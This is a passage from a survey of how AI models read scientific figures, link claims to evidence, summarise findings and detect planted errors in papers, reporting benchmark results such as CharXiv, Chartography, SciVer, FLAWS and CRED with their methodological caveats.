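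The model still failed 15 of the 57 questions after the hint, so finding the data was not its only difficulty. In the example, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, made mistakes both in choosing the arm and in reading the value when it had no help. With the hint, it chose the blue arm but read the median as about zero. With the tiles, it still chose the wrong arm. It chose the blue arm and read the median as about 0.5 only when it had both. Over all 57 questions, it succeeded on 25 without help, 32 with the hint and 36 with both.

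Better images alone are therefore unlikely to fix figure reading in models like these. But the tiles were always the same four quarters of each figure, and a model that can choose which parts to enlarge may gain much more.

### Chemistry, legends, diagrams and calibration plots

MaCBench, which tests vision-language models on problems in chemistry and materials science, found a similar divide between reading a value and connecting several pieces of evidence. Models did well at recognising laboratory equipment and extracting numbers directly from images, but much worse when they had to reason about positions, combine images with text, or draw a conclusion in several steps (results summarised in D'Souza, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026, *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI*).

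Some figure tests don't require the model to find the relevant panel. D'Souza and colleagues describe a set of 1,951 figures from papers on depositing and etching very thin layers of material. Annotators marked the position of each panel, so a model can be shown the relevant one. This makes it easier to test how well a model interprets a panel, but a good score would not show that the model could have found the panel itself.

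To read a line in even a single chart, a reader may have to find its name in the legend, note the colour and look for that colour in the plot. *LegendBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with computer-generated charts, whose legends can be changed without changing the data. Its separate questions about each chart cover what the legend shows, which marks it refers to, sometimes the marks' values, and finally something that requires reasoning, such as a comparison.

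GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83.81% of individual questions correctly, but only 52.43% of whole series. It answered 74.16% of the reasoning questions correctly. A series normally ends with a reasoning question, so in about 22% of series the model must have answered the final question correctly after failing an earlier one. That is roughly three in ten of its correct final answers. This figure isn't directly comparable with CrossPanel's, because the model answered each question separately and may have misread the legend at first but read it correctly for the final question. Still, it suggests that larger models also give right answers with unreliable support.

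Models can also use the legend as a shortcut. Chart designers often list lines in the legend in the same order as they appear in the plot, so a model asked where one line ranks can give its position in the legend without looking at the line. Zhang, Tang and colleagues reordered the legends to see whether Qwen3.5-27B did this. Its accuracy was 58% when the two orders matched. When they differed, it gave the correct rank in 30% of its answers and the line's position in the legend in 36%.

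Diagrams of a method or a process raise a different question, which is whether a program could turn the diagram into text first and let the model reason from that. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, tried this with 240 flowcharts and 720 questions, such as which boxes come directly after a given box. They gave the same Qwen3.5 model, with its reasoning mode turned off, one of three inputs:

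| Input | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The data from which the flowchart was drawn | 87.1% |
| The image | 27.2% to 28.8% |
| Text that the model had extracted from the image | 22.8% |

The image score is a range because 11 responses are missing. The comparison favors the source data in one respect, because the answers to 124 questions were labels that were in the data but often not printed in the flowchart. The model got 123 of these right from the data and none from the image. Without these questions, it still scores about 85% from the data and 33% from the image.

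Accurate text can therefore replace a diagram for this model, but the model could not produce that text itself. Much of the text it extracted was correctly formatted but wrong. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues retried the badly formatted extractions, the number of usable ones rose from 196 to 238 out of 240, but accuracy rose by less than one point. In a separate experiment, they altered the source data. Changing an irrelevant connection had little effect, but changing a single one that mattered to the question reduced accuracy to almost zero, so even a nearly perfect transcript can be inadequate if it lacks that connection.

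The result doesn't hold for generated flowcharts of computer programs or for logic circuits. On these, the same model scored close to the maximum both from the images and from its own extracted text, once it had repaired the badly formatted extractions.

A model can also see a plot correctly without knowing what it means. Engineers tune a quantum computer by running short experiments and inspecting plots of the results. *QCalEval* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 243 such cases, most of them simulated. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score of the general-purpose models, at 72.3 out of 100. It scored 88.5 for describing the plots, but only 57.2 for deciding whether an experiment had worked as expected, needed different settings or had gone wrong in some other way.

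Most of the errors overstated how well an experiment had gone. Models classified 60.7% of the experiments that needed different settings as having behaved as expected. When Cao and colleagues asked for a more specific diagnosis, 85% of the wrong answers mistook a failure for a success. An agent that made this mistake would keep using a badly tuned instrument.

Cao and colleagues found that the strongest models diagnosed new plots much better after seeing one labelled plot for each possible outcome. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 71.2 to 89.8, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 60.5 to 89.4. These models could evidently see the relevant features but needed to learn what each kind of failure looks like. Several smaller or open models did worse with the examples, including Qwen3.5-9B, which lost 18.4 points.

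### Scores of flagship models

CrossPanel tested mostly small or cheap models and none of the flagship models of late 2026. Developers and testing companies have published scores for stronger models on other figure tests, and those scores show fast progress.

CharXiv, the best known of these tests, has 2,323 charts from papers on the preprint server arXiv. Some of its questions are about basic elements, such as a label, while its reasoning questions require the reader to combine information from across the chart. When it came out in 2024, GPT-4o answered 47.1% of the reasoning questions correctly and people answered 80.5%. Mercor, a company that tests AI models, now lists scores of 92.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.1% for Qwen 3.8-Max and 94.6% for GPT-5.5. The large gap of 2024 has closed on this test, though the comparison with people is approximate because Mercor doesn't state whether its scores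 cover only the reasoning questions.

The same models scored about ten points lower on Mercor's own extended version, at 82.7% to 82.9%. Muse Spark 1.1 has the highest score listed for that version, 86.4%. Mercor doesn't explain the drop or report a human score. The new questions may be harder, or contamination may have raised the scores on the original test, which has been public since 2024.

*ChartMuseum* (2025), a later test, introduced 1,162 questions about real charts, chosen because models were still weak at reasoning that is hard to do in words. In an experiment with artificial charts, models became much less accurate as the charts became more complex, while people remained accurate. By 2026 several models had scored above 80% on the ChartMuseum questions, according to the data company Surge AI. The company also thinks many of the remaining errors on older chart tests come from wrong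 reference answers.

Surge AI built a harder test, Chartography, with 100 tasks on specialised charts, including survival curves from medical trials, contour maps and plots of how an electronic system responds to different frequencies. Professionals who use such charts wrote the questions and set a range of acceptable answers for each. Many of these types of chart appear in scientific papers, although the test is not limited to figures from papers.

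The best model at first, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 45%, but Mercor lists it at 92.1% on CharXiv. Surge AI found that models often chose the correct curve but misjudged its position, for instance by reading a peak two gridlines too low. They also missed thin or faint features. In one diagram of flows between sectors, every model found the largest flow into a sector but missed three thinner ones beside it. Longer reasoning often didn't help, because the model kept its first misreading and built on it.

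Scores have since risen quickly. On Surge AI's leaderboard in late November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Claude Opus 5.5 66.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol was still at 45%.

Tools make as much difference as a new generation of models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports Chartography scores with and without an image-cropping tool and a place to run code:

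| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |

With tools, a model can enlarge the part of a chart it needs and use code to analyse the image. Most of the errors these models made without tools could therefore have been avoided without new training. CrossPanel's result with tiles is also limited evidence, because the model could not choose how the image was divided. The same model can read figures well or badly depending on whether a copilot or agent gives it these tools.

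Neither Chartography nor CrossPanel includes a human score, so it is hard to tell how far the best models still are from expert readers. On familiar charts, the strongest models match or exceed the human score in CharXiv. On specialised charts, the best model on Surge AI's leaderboard fails 28% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 with tools fails about 14%. Anthropic's figures predate Claude Opus 5.5, which beat Fable 5.1 by 20 points on Surge AI's leaderboard, so the best current failure rate with tools is probably lower.

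Flagship models would probably do better on CrossPanel too, and give fewer right answers with wrong evidence. If a model got 90% of the answers right, about 4% of those right answers would be lucky guesses, according to the correction for guessing. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had the second-highest share of right answers, gave right answers with wrong evidence more often than the correction predicted, so a high score alone doesn't show how reliable a model's evidence is.

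## Tests of linking claims to evidence

A model that reads a figure correctly must still determine whether the figure supports the authors' conclusion. This requires finding the claim and the passage, table or figure that bears on it, then judging whether that evidence is strong enough.

Suppose the classifier paper states in its abstract that its training method "improves image classifiers". The main results table shows that the large version's accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.8%, and a table in the appendix shows that the small version's went from 64.0% to 64.1%. A model that finds the claim and the main table can truthfully report that accuracy rose, but the evidence is narrower than the claim. It covers one run each of two sizes of one classifier on one dataset, and only the large one clearly improved. This supports something like "the method raised the large classifier's accuracy by 3.6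 points in one run on this dataset". No number in the paper contradicts the abstract, so a model that only looks for contradictions would miss the overstatement.

### Finding claims and their evidence

CLAIM-BENCH tests whether models can find claims and the evidence for them. For Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, four PhD students marked the claims in 100 AI papers from 2024 and the evidence for each claim. They chose papers of up to 20 pages without much mathematics. Six models, most of them from 2024, then did the same job. The table gives each model's best results, in percentages:

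| Model | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66 | 57 | 34 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62 | 60 | 33 | 66 |
| Llama 70B | 60 | 56 | 42 | 49 |
| Gemini (experimental) | 48 | 64 | 30 | 52 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 40 | 72 | 25 | 63 |
| Ministral 8B | 39 | 61 | 31 | 52 |

Evidence was the harder part. Most of the passages that models offered as evidence were not ones the annotators had chosen. (In their text, Javaji and colleagues give GPT-4 Turbo a higher recall for claims, 81%, which may come from a different prompting strategy.)

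Researchers tested three ways of prompting models to link claims to evidence. A model could do everything from one prompt, find all the claims first and then all the evidence, or search the paper again for each claim. Splitting up the work raised recall, especially in long papers, where models given a single prompt missed more. But it took longer and produced more doubtful links. GPT-4 Turbo took less than 200 seconds with one prompt and about 500 when it handled claims one at a time, while Llama often took more than 1,200. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed under 200 seconds with every strategy, but it returned 174 claim-evidence pairs when it found all the claims first and 639 when it searched separately for each claim.

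Javaji and colleagues report the distance in sentences between linked claims and evidence, but not the precision or recall of the links. Models linked passages that were further apart than the ones people linked. The models may have connected early claims to late results or matched unrelated passages, and distance alone isn't enough to distinguish the two. Javaji and colleagues also prompted the models to judge whether the evidence justified each claim, but the four main measures don't score those judgments.

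The scores understate how well the models did, because the annotators disagreed with each other. When a second group annotated 30 of the papers again, the two sets of annotations had an $F_1$ of 0.76 for claims, 0.66 for evidence and 0.62 for links. The best model scores were 0.59 for claims and 0.47 for evidence. A fair target for a model is therefore closer to 0.7 than to 1, and some of the passages counted as errors are ones that another careful reader would have accepted.

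On Cohen's κ, a stricter measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.66 for claims but only 0.30 for evidence. Javaji and colleagues point out that several sentences can support the same claim, and that annotators often chose different but equally valid ones. It is also unsettled how many claims a paper makes, because one sentence can contain several. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing answers back to papers, no standard test exists for extracting a complete set of separate claims.

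### Checking claims against text, tables and charts

In other tests, such as RPC-Bench's true-or-false questions, the model is given a claim and must judge whether the evidence agrees with it. For *SciVer*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had 18 graduate students write 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer science papers. Checking a claim requires at least one table or chart, and often several pieces of evidence. The annotators made false claims by adding factual errors to true ones.

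The claims fall into four groups. Direct claims need one piece of information, and parallel claims need several separate pieces. Sequential claims need a chain of steps, and analytical claims also need knowledge of the field. o4-mini, a model from April 2025, had the highest overall accuracy, at 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on direct claims to 67.6% on analytical ones. GPT-4o had a smaller drop, from 77.0% to 73.8%, and Mistral Small 3.1 did slightly better on analytical claims than on direct ones.

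Two experts averaged 93.8% on a sample of 40 claims, or five mistakes in 80 judgements. The sample is too small to compare the four groups, but the overall gap of 16 points is too large to explain by chance. The gap may still understate the difficulty of checking a real paper, because models received an average of 567 words of text with one or two tables or charts, so most of the searching was already done.

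Another weakness of edited claims is that their wording may reveal which ones are false. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task*, avoided this by editing the evidence instead of the claims. Their competition used real sentences from 180 papers in machine learning, language processing and medicine. Most claims came with two versions of a table or figure, the original and one that an annotator had altered, for example by changing a value or swapping two labels. A system succeeded on a pair only if it accepted the original and rejected the altered version. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of pairs.

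The top two systems succeeded on 98.1% of pairs by comparing the two versions, but a scientist reading a paper has only one. The best system that judged each item alone, from the team TakasuLab, succeeded on 73.8%. On a separate development set, also without comparisons, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 74.4% of pairs and GPT-5.6 Sol on 70.2%. Both are 2026 models, so the problem persists in models newer than those tested in CLAIM-BENCH and SciVer.

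TakasuLab's system misjudged about 122 of the 906 test items and failed about 113 of the 432 pairs, so at most nine pairs can contain two mistakes. In nearly all the failed pairs, the system must therefore have given the same verdict on both versions.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of this is the models' fault. In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who built one of the two top systems, examined its remaining errors and blamed most of them on faulty reference answers or on swapped labels that leave no visible trace. The point about labels is only partly convincing, because a model can reject a claim without noticing the swap. If the claim is that method A beats method B and the altered figure shows B ahead, reading the figure correctly is enough. Ho and colleagues consider most of the mismatches fairly easy for people to spot, although they report no human score.

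### Judging whether the support is strong enough

Neither the competition systems nor the models in SciVer were tested on a claim like the one in the classifier paper's abstract. In both tests, people made the false items by editing existing material. Ho and colleagues also excluded claims that depend on a subjective phrase such as "large margin". In real papers, authors seldom contradict their own tables, but they do overstate their findings.

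*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly, with 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 AI papers. Each claim has a score from 0, for wording that fits the evidence, to 1, for clear overstatement. In one demonstration, the researchers reworded a single claim several times without changing the evidence. Their trained model gave 0.85 to a version in which the authors "formally prove" an effect they had only observed, and 0.1 to a version that began "our observations suggest".

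Without special training, the best models, including GPT-5 mini (2025), reached an agreement of 0.49 with the reference scores, where 1 would mean identical scores. Training raised a small Qwen model's agreement from 0.32 to 0.58. But the reference scores came from a panel of eight other models, which also saw the papers' peer reviews, and two people checked only 30 of them. The results therefore measure how well a model matches the panel, and the panel could miss the same problems the model does. A model may also learn to flag strong wording, which would catch "formally prove" but not "improves image classifiers", where the wording is modest but the scope is too wide.

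*PaperMind* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a task called Critical Assessment, in which models answer 294 questions from real peer reviews of computer science papers. They can search the paper and the web. A model judge graded the answers out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 2.64, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a far smaller model, scored 2.42. Such a small gap between unequal models suggests that the task or the judge separates good answers from bad ones poorly. On a second measure, word overlap with the reference, Gemini scored below Claude 3 Haiku. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

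Despite its name, the task uses weaknesses that reviewers had already found rather than asking models to find them. Zhao and colleagues kept only questions where the authors' reply led the reviewer to raise the paper's score, so the reference answers favor the authors' position, as in RPC-Bench. When a reviewer's question had a false premise, Qwen3-VL-4B usually answered it without challenging the premise.

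### Summaries that go beyond the study

Models can also create a mismatch between claim and evidence when they restate a finding. In one case, researchers had found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. Its summary left out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

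Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this kind of change in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. A conclusion counted as generalised if it did any of three things:

- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective";
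- used the present tense, where a past-tense result would refer only to the people studied;
- recommended an action.

The table gives the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and the summaries of them by the models tested in March 2025:

| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
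| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse. That request was general, so the result doesn't show that a specific instruction to keep the doses, the participants and the past tense would also fail. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was twice the abstracts', and with only 100 abstracts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that it was faithful.

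Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of the 100 full articles with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, in which experts summarise medical research for other experts. The human summaries did not generalise significantly more than the articles. The odds that a model's summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for a human one (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts. Less specialised human writers, such as those in university press offices, might have done worse than the experts.

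The measure depends on grammar and counts some slight changes, such as a summary saying that bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers where the abstract said "was associated". Peters and Chin-Yee assessed only whether the original text contained the broader conclusions, not whether they were justified, so the rates are not rates of false statements. One possible cause of the broader conclusions is that models understand general statements differently from the scientists who write them. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that scientists, lay people and two leading models differed in how broadly they interpreted such statements.

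No one seems to have published a replication with 2026 models. The models in the study are well over a year old, and they varied so much that their average is a poor guide to any current system.

### When the abstract already overstates

A summary can be faithful to a source that claims too much. Of the 200 abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, 54% already contained a generalised conclusion. A model that copied one of these conclusions exactly would have made no error by the study's standard.

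Authors also tend to state their findings more cautiously later in a paper. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B rate how strongly authors stated their main result in each section of articles from eight journals. In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating of any section, including the abstract. All the ratings came from one model, and no one checked them against human judgement, but Thelwall's aim was to see how a model would interpret the text. The finding matters most for research agents that index only abstracts, because they miss the more cautious wording in the discussion.

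Machine learning abstracts have also become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from before and after the spread of language models and found that words such as "may" and "suggest" had become 22.8% less frequent. This fits the idea that AI writing tools remove expressions of doubt, although the comparison can't show that they caused the change.

A model may recognise an overstatement and repeat it anyway. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested models on cancer-trial abstracts with "spin", which presents a result more favourably than the data justify. The models could detect spin when asked to. But when they interpreted the results, spin influenced them more than it influenced clinicians and medical researchers, and they repeated it in plain-language summaries. A scientist who wants to know whether a claim is overstated should therefore ask the model that separately and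 give it the full paper.

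## Experiments with planted errors

To grade a model's answer about whether a paper overstates its findings, someone has to know what is wrong with the paper. Experimenters can make sure of this by inserting errors into sound papers. They then ask a model to find the errors and measure its recall.

In the classifier paper, they might rewrite one sentence of the methods to say that the authors tried several learning rates and kept the one that scored best on the test images. Those images are meant to show how well the classifier does on pictures that played no part in building it. If they were used to choose the learning rate, the 74.8% is probably too high and the gain of 3.6 points may not be real, though no number in the paper would look wrong.

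The alternative is to collect papers with real mistakes, such as retracted ones. Retraction notices often don't specify the error (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *FLAWS*), so people have to identify each one by hand. Planting errors also lets experimenters choose the type and severity of the mistake. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a model can't look up a newly planted error online, because nobody has written about it. A model with web access could still find the original paper and compare the two versions.

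### Why finding an error is harder than answering a question

A question about a paper usually gives the reader somewhere to start. *Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bone-growth study in which researchers labelled new bone twice with a dye called calcein, one day apart, and reported growth rates that can't be validly measured over so short an interval. A reader who is asked what problems a short interval between calcein labels causes can search for "calcein" and answer from the surrounding passages. If the reader is asked only to check the methods for measurement problems, they have to notice the interval, know that it is too short, and connect it to the rates reported two pages later.

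If the error invalidates a result, the reader also has to work out what depends on the incorrect statement. In the classifier paper, the sentence about choosing the learning rate affects the headline number, while a wrong date in the same paragraph might affect nothing.

ScholScan, a test by Li and colleagues, has 1,800 tasks of this kind, drawn from 715 papers in 13 fields. Only some of the errors are planted. To make these, Gemini 2.5 Pro edited accepted papers, changing sentences in several places to create each error. Other errors come from public reviews of rejected papers. In a third group, the paper misrepresents a source it cites, and the model being tested has to compare the two. Ten experts checked 3,500 candidate tasks, discarded 1,700, and revised 1,541 of the 1,800 they kept.

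The best score was 30.3 out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro reading text. GPT-5 scored 22.5 from text and 19.2 from page images. These numbers are much lower than recall would be, because an answer loses points in several ways even when it finds the error:

$$\text{score} = \text{detection} \times \sqrt{\text{location} \times \text{reasoning}} \times \text{penalty}$$

Detection is 1 if the answer includes the target error and 0 if it doesn't. Location grades the evidence the model cites, and reasoning is the square of the share of steps it gets right, counted from the first step. The penalty shrinks the score for each unrelated problem the model lists. Suppose a model finds the error, cites exactly the right evidence, gets the first two of three steps right and mentions three other problems:

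$$1 \times \sqrt{1 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2} \times 0.44 \approx 0.30$$

That is about Gemini's average. The penalty discourages models from listing every conceivable fault, but it also applies when the other problems are real. A careful reader who found the planted error and three genuine flaws would lose more than half of the available points.

The nine models tested on both text and page images scored an average of 4.81 points higher with text. Some models, however, were better at finding errors in formulas and calculations when given images. GPT-5 scored 13.8 on these errors with images and 4.7 with text. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to formulas and tables that software lost when extracting the text.

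Li and colleagues also tried eight retrieval systems, and none brought a significant improvement. One reason is that a request to check the methods for measurement problems doesn't resemble any particular passage. Another is that some errors show only when two passages are compared. One of the papers gives a dose of 1.5 mg/kg in its first figure and 15 mg/kg in its fifth. Either number looks fine by itself, so the model can't see the error if the system retrieves only one of them.

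ScholScan's requests still give some help by naming a type of problem and sometimes a section, hints that a scientist opening a new paper doesn't have.

### Errors that break a paper's main claims

FLAWS asks models to search a whole paper without that help. Xi and colleagues started with 623 papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. To reduce contamination, they used only papers first posted after January 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each planted errors, separately, in five steps:

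1. The model read the paper's source file and listed its main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual mistake that undermined the claim.
3. A fresh instance of the same model discarded invalid errors, such as those that only restated a limitation the authors had admitted, and errors that looked too easy.
4. Another fresh instance, told that someone had broken a claim, tried to find each remaining error. Xi and colleagues discarded the errors it found.
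5. They turned the edited files into PDFs and kept one error per paper.

This produced 713 paper-error pairs, 448 from Gemini and 265 from GPT-5. Human annotators examined both models' errors in 59 papers and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT-5's to be real mistakes.

The tested models received the PDF and listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, starting with the most serious. A model succeeded if any of these matched a passage that contained the planted error or was affected by it. A match counted if either a word-by-word comparison or a model judge found it. These automatic verdicts agreed with the annotators in 246 of the 253 cases where the annotators agreed with each other.

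FLAWS therefore measures whether a model can locate an error. It does not separately score whether the model identifies what is wrong, so a model that picks the right passage for the wrong reason gets full credit. In the classifier paper, for example, a model could succeed by flagging the sentence about learning rates as lacking detail.

The table gives the percentage of errors that each model located within its first one, three and ten passages:

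| Model | First passage | First three | First ten | Passages usually returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0 | 19.2 | 39.1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8 | 16.3 | 23.4 | 4 to 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 21.5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 4 |

GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 19 points with ten passages, but by less than four points with three passages. Much of the difference comes from how many passages each model returned. A scientist with time to check only three passages would gain little from choosing GPT-5.

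The scores are also low partly by design. In the fourth step, GPT-5 found 726 (53%) of the 1,358 errors left after the filter for easy ones. Xi and colleagues then tested models on the remaining errors, so GPT-5's score of 39.1% doesn't mean that it would miss three in five serious mistakes.

In the final test, GPT-5 located 30.9% of the errors that it had planted and then failed to find during filtering. The final test used more lenient scoring, which may explain some of this. But a model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so running it several times would probably catch more errors.

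*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had the opposite problem, because the first version of its test was too easy to show differences between leading models. Deleting text made better errors than adding mistakes. If a paper no longer says how the researchers assigned people to groups, for example, a reader has to notice the omission. Different models tended to catch different errors, which is a reason to combine their reports.

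Experimenters can make almost any model look good or bad by choosing easier or harder errors. To tell whether models are improving, we need to give old and new ones the same test.

### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) make such a comparison for policy evaluation, the branch of economics that estimates the effects of taxes, subsidies, laws and regulations. They needed automatic checks because their project had used AI to write 1,000 papers, too many to review by hand.

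They began with a list of the errors such a paper can contain, which they call the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). Suppose a paper reports that its authors downloaded data from the US Census Bureau, used a particular type of regression, and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. A good checker should catch any of these statements that is false.

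Recall on the CRED benchmark rose quickly. In early 2025, the first models trained to reason at length found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found five in six. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%.

Over the past year, the lowest price at which a system could find half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90. The lowest price for finding 20% of them fell more than 400-fold in eight months. Groups made up mostly of open-weight models were especially cheap for what they found. Finding half of the errors is far from enough to approve a paper, but at these prices a project can afford to check every draft several times.

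The 99% recall comes from papers with a single known error, and recall was lower when a paper contained more than one. By September 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had tested 80 combinations of model and settings on the single-error papers but only 18 on papers with two errors, and those 18 did not include all the newest models. Recall may have dropped because models stop checking carefully once they have found a serious error. A badly flawed paper may well have several errors, so the lower figure matters more for the papers that most need checking.

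The models' confidence was also poorly calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the findings it gives 90% confidence are correct, so a project could send only the doubtful cases to an economist. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that current confidence scores aren't good enough to decide which papers can skip human review, so people are still needed even if a checker has very high recall.

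They measured precision, the share of reported errors that were real, only with an older model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. There is therefore no precision figure to go with Codex 5.6 Sol's 99%.

### Errors in clinical trials

An October 2026 medRxiv preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California found similar results in medicine. It tested 15 models on clinical trial reports. The weakest found 53% of the errors and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, according to *AI Checked Medical Research*, a Polish news report by Geekweek. Human reviewers in an earlier study had found 27%.

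In that 2008 study, 607 reviewers received three trial reports with deliberate mistakes in their methods, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients to treatments. Rust's team gave the same manuscripts to the models. The models may have been trained on the manuscripts or the study's findings, because both had existed for years.

To control for this, the team added a second set of trials, published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error, according to the Russian news report *Large Language Models Beat People at Finding Methodological Errors in Clinical Studies* (Gomenyuk, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors in the newer papers, slightly more than its overall score. (Gomenyuk gives 99% as the top of the range for all 15 models, but Geekweek specifies that it applies to the newer papers.) If the model had succeeded by remembering the older papers, it should have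 done worse on the newer ones.

The control is incomplete because it changed the papers but not the types of error. A model could have learned which types to expect from discussions of the 2008 study and used that knowledge on both sets of papers. Medical journals also publish detailed guidance on how to report a trial. The best-known example, CONSORT, dates from 1996 and probably appears many times in models' training data. Such knowledge helps real reviewers too, but it may make trial reports easier to check than papers in fields without similar guidance.

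Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews blind against a fixed answer key. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Anthropic makes both judges and the top scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, so the judges might have favoured its style, but the fixed key left them less room to do so than a general question about quality would have. Such a bias could matter for Claude Opus 5.5's small lead over GPT-6.1 Sol, but the gap between either model and the human reviewers is too large for it to matter.

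Another weakness of the comparison with people is that the reviewers did not know the manuscripts contained deliberate errors, and they might have found more if asked to look for them. Instructions affect models' performance too. Xi and colleagues recount a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked to find errors.

Still, low human scores are not surprising. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment, perhaps the same one, in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine serious errors in trial manuscripts, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one or none. Even the weakest model in the preprint found about twice the human share. Current models very probably find more mistakes of these 14 types than a typical reviewer does, but how many more is uncertain.

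Gomenyuk is more cautious about replacing reviewers with models and compares the models to a spelling checker. An error in a manuscript doesn't necessarily mean that the trial went wrong. If a report doesn't mention ethics committee approval, the researchers may have obtained it and forgotten to say so. A model that reads only the manuscript can't tell whether they obtained it.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

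The CRED codebook and the clinical-trial study's 14 error types are both fixed lists. A fixed list lets researchers compare models on each type of error, but a high score shows only that a model can find the types listed. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that their list is complete, and they expect to revise it. New experimental techniques can go wrong in ways that no list yet includes.

Xi and colleagues planted errors that targeted each paper's claims, rather than working from a fixed list. But these errors are still limited to ones that a language model can invent and fit into the text.

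Authors' own mistakes may also read differently from planted ones. An author who misunderstands a statistical test will probably describe the test, the results and the conclusion in a way that fits the misunderstanding. When someone plants an error in a sound paper, the rest of the text still describes the correct work, and a leftover sentence may contradict the edit. A model could find the error from that contradiction without understanding why the new method is wrong. In the classifier paper, an appendix that still describes a separate set of images for choosing the learning rate would reveal the planted error.

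FLAWS and ScholScan both try to prevent this by changing several passages at once, and annotators of FLAWS noticed no surface inconsistencies in the papers they checked. But a model that compares every sentence with every other may detect contradictions that people miss. *Tampered ML* (2026) avoids the problem more directly by showing a model two short, closely matched designs for an experiment and asking which is sounder. The model has to judge the consequence of the changed choice, but doesn't have to find that choice in a long paper.

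Some planted errors also aren't errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) planted mistakes in 74 papers from eight subject areas, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. Some were as small as a plus sign changed to a minus. When the researchers examined 40 of the planted mistakes, they judged 33 to be real errors, two not to be errors and five to be ambiguous. If the whole set is similar, a model that reported every real error and nothing else would score between about 83% and 95%, depending on how it treated the ambiguous ones, and a model that scored 100% would have reported some things that aren't wrong.

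### Why recall needs a false-alarm rate

Recall tends to rise when a model reports more problems. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) therefore argues, from tests on computer code and scientific results, that a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate and the rule for what counts as serious enough to report. In FLAWS, for example, GPT-5 usually returned nine passages, and in 61% of the papers none of them contained the planted error. Some of those passages may have pointed to real weaknesses, but the score doesn't distinguish them from false alarms.

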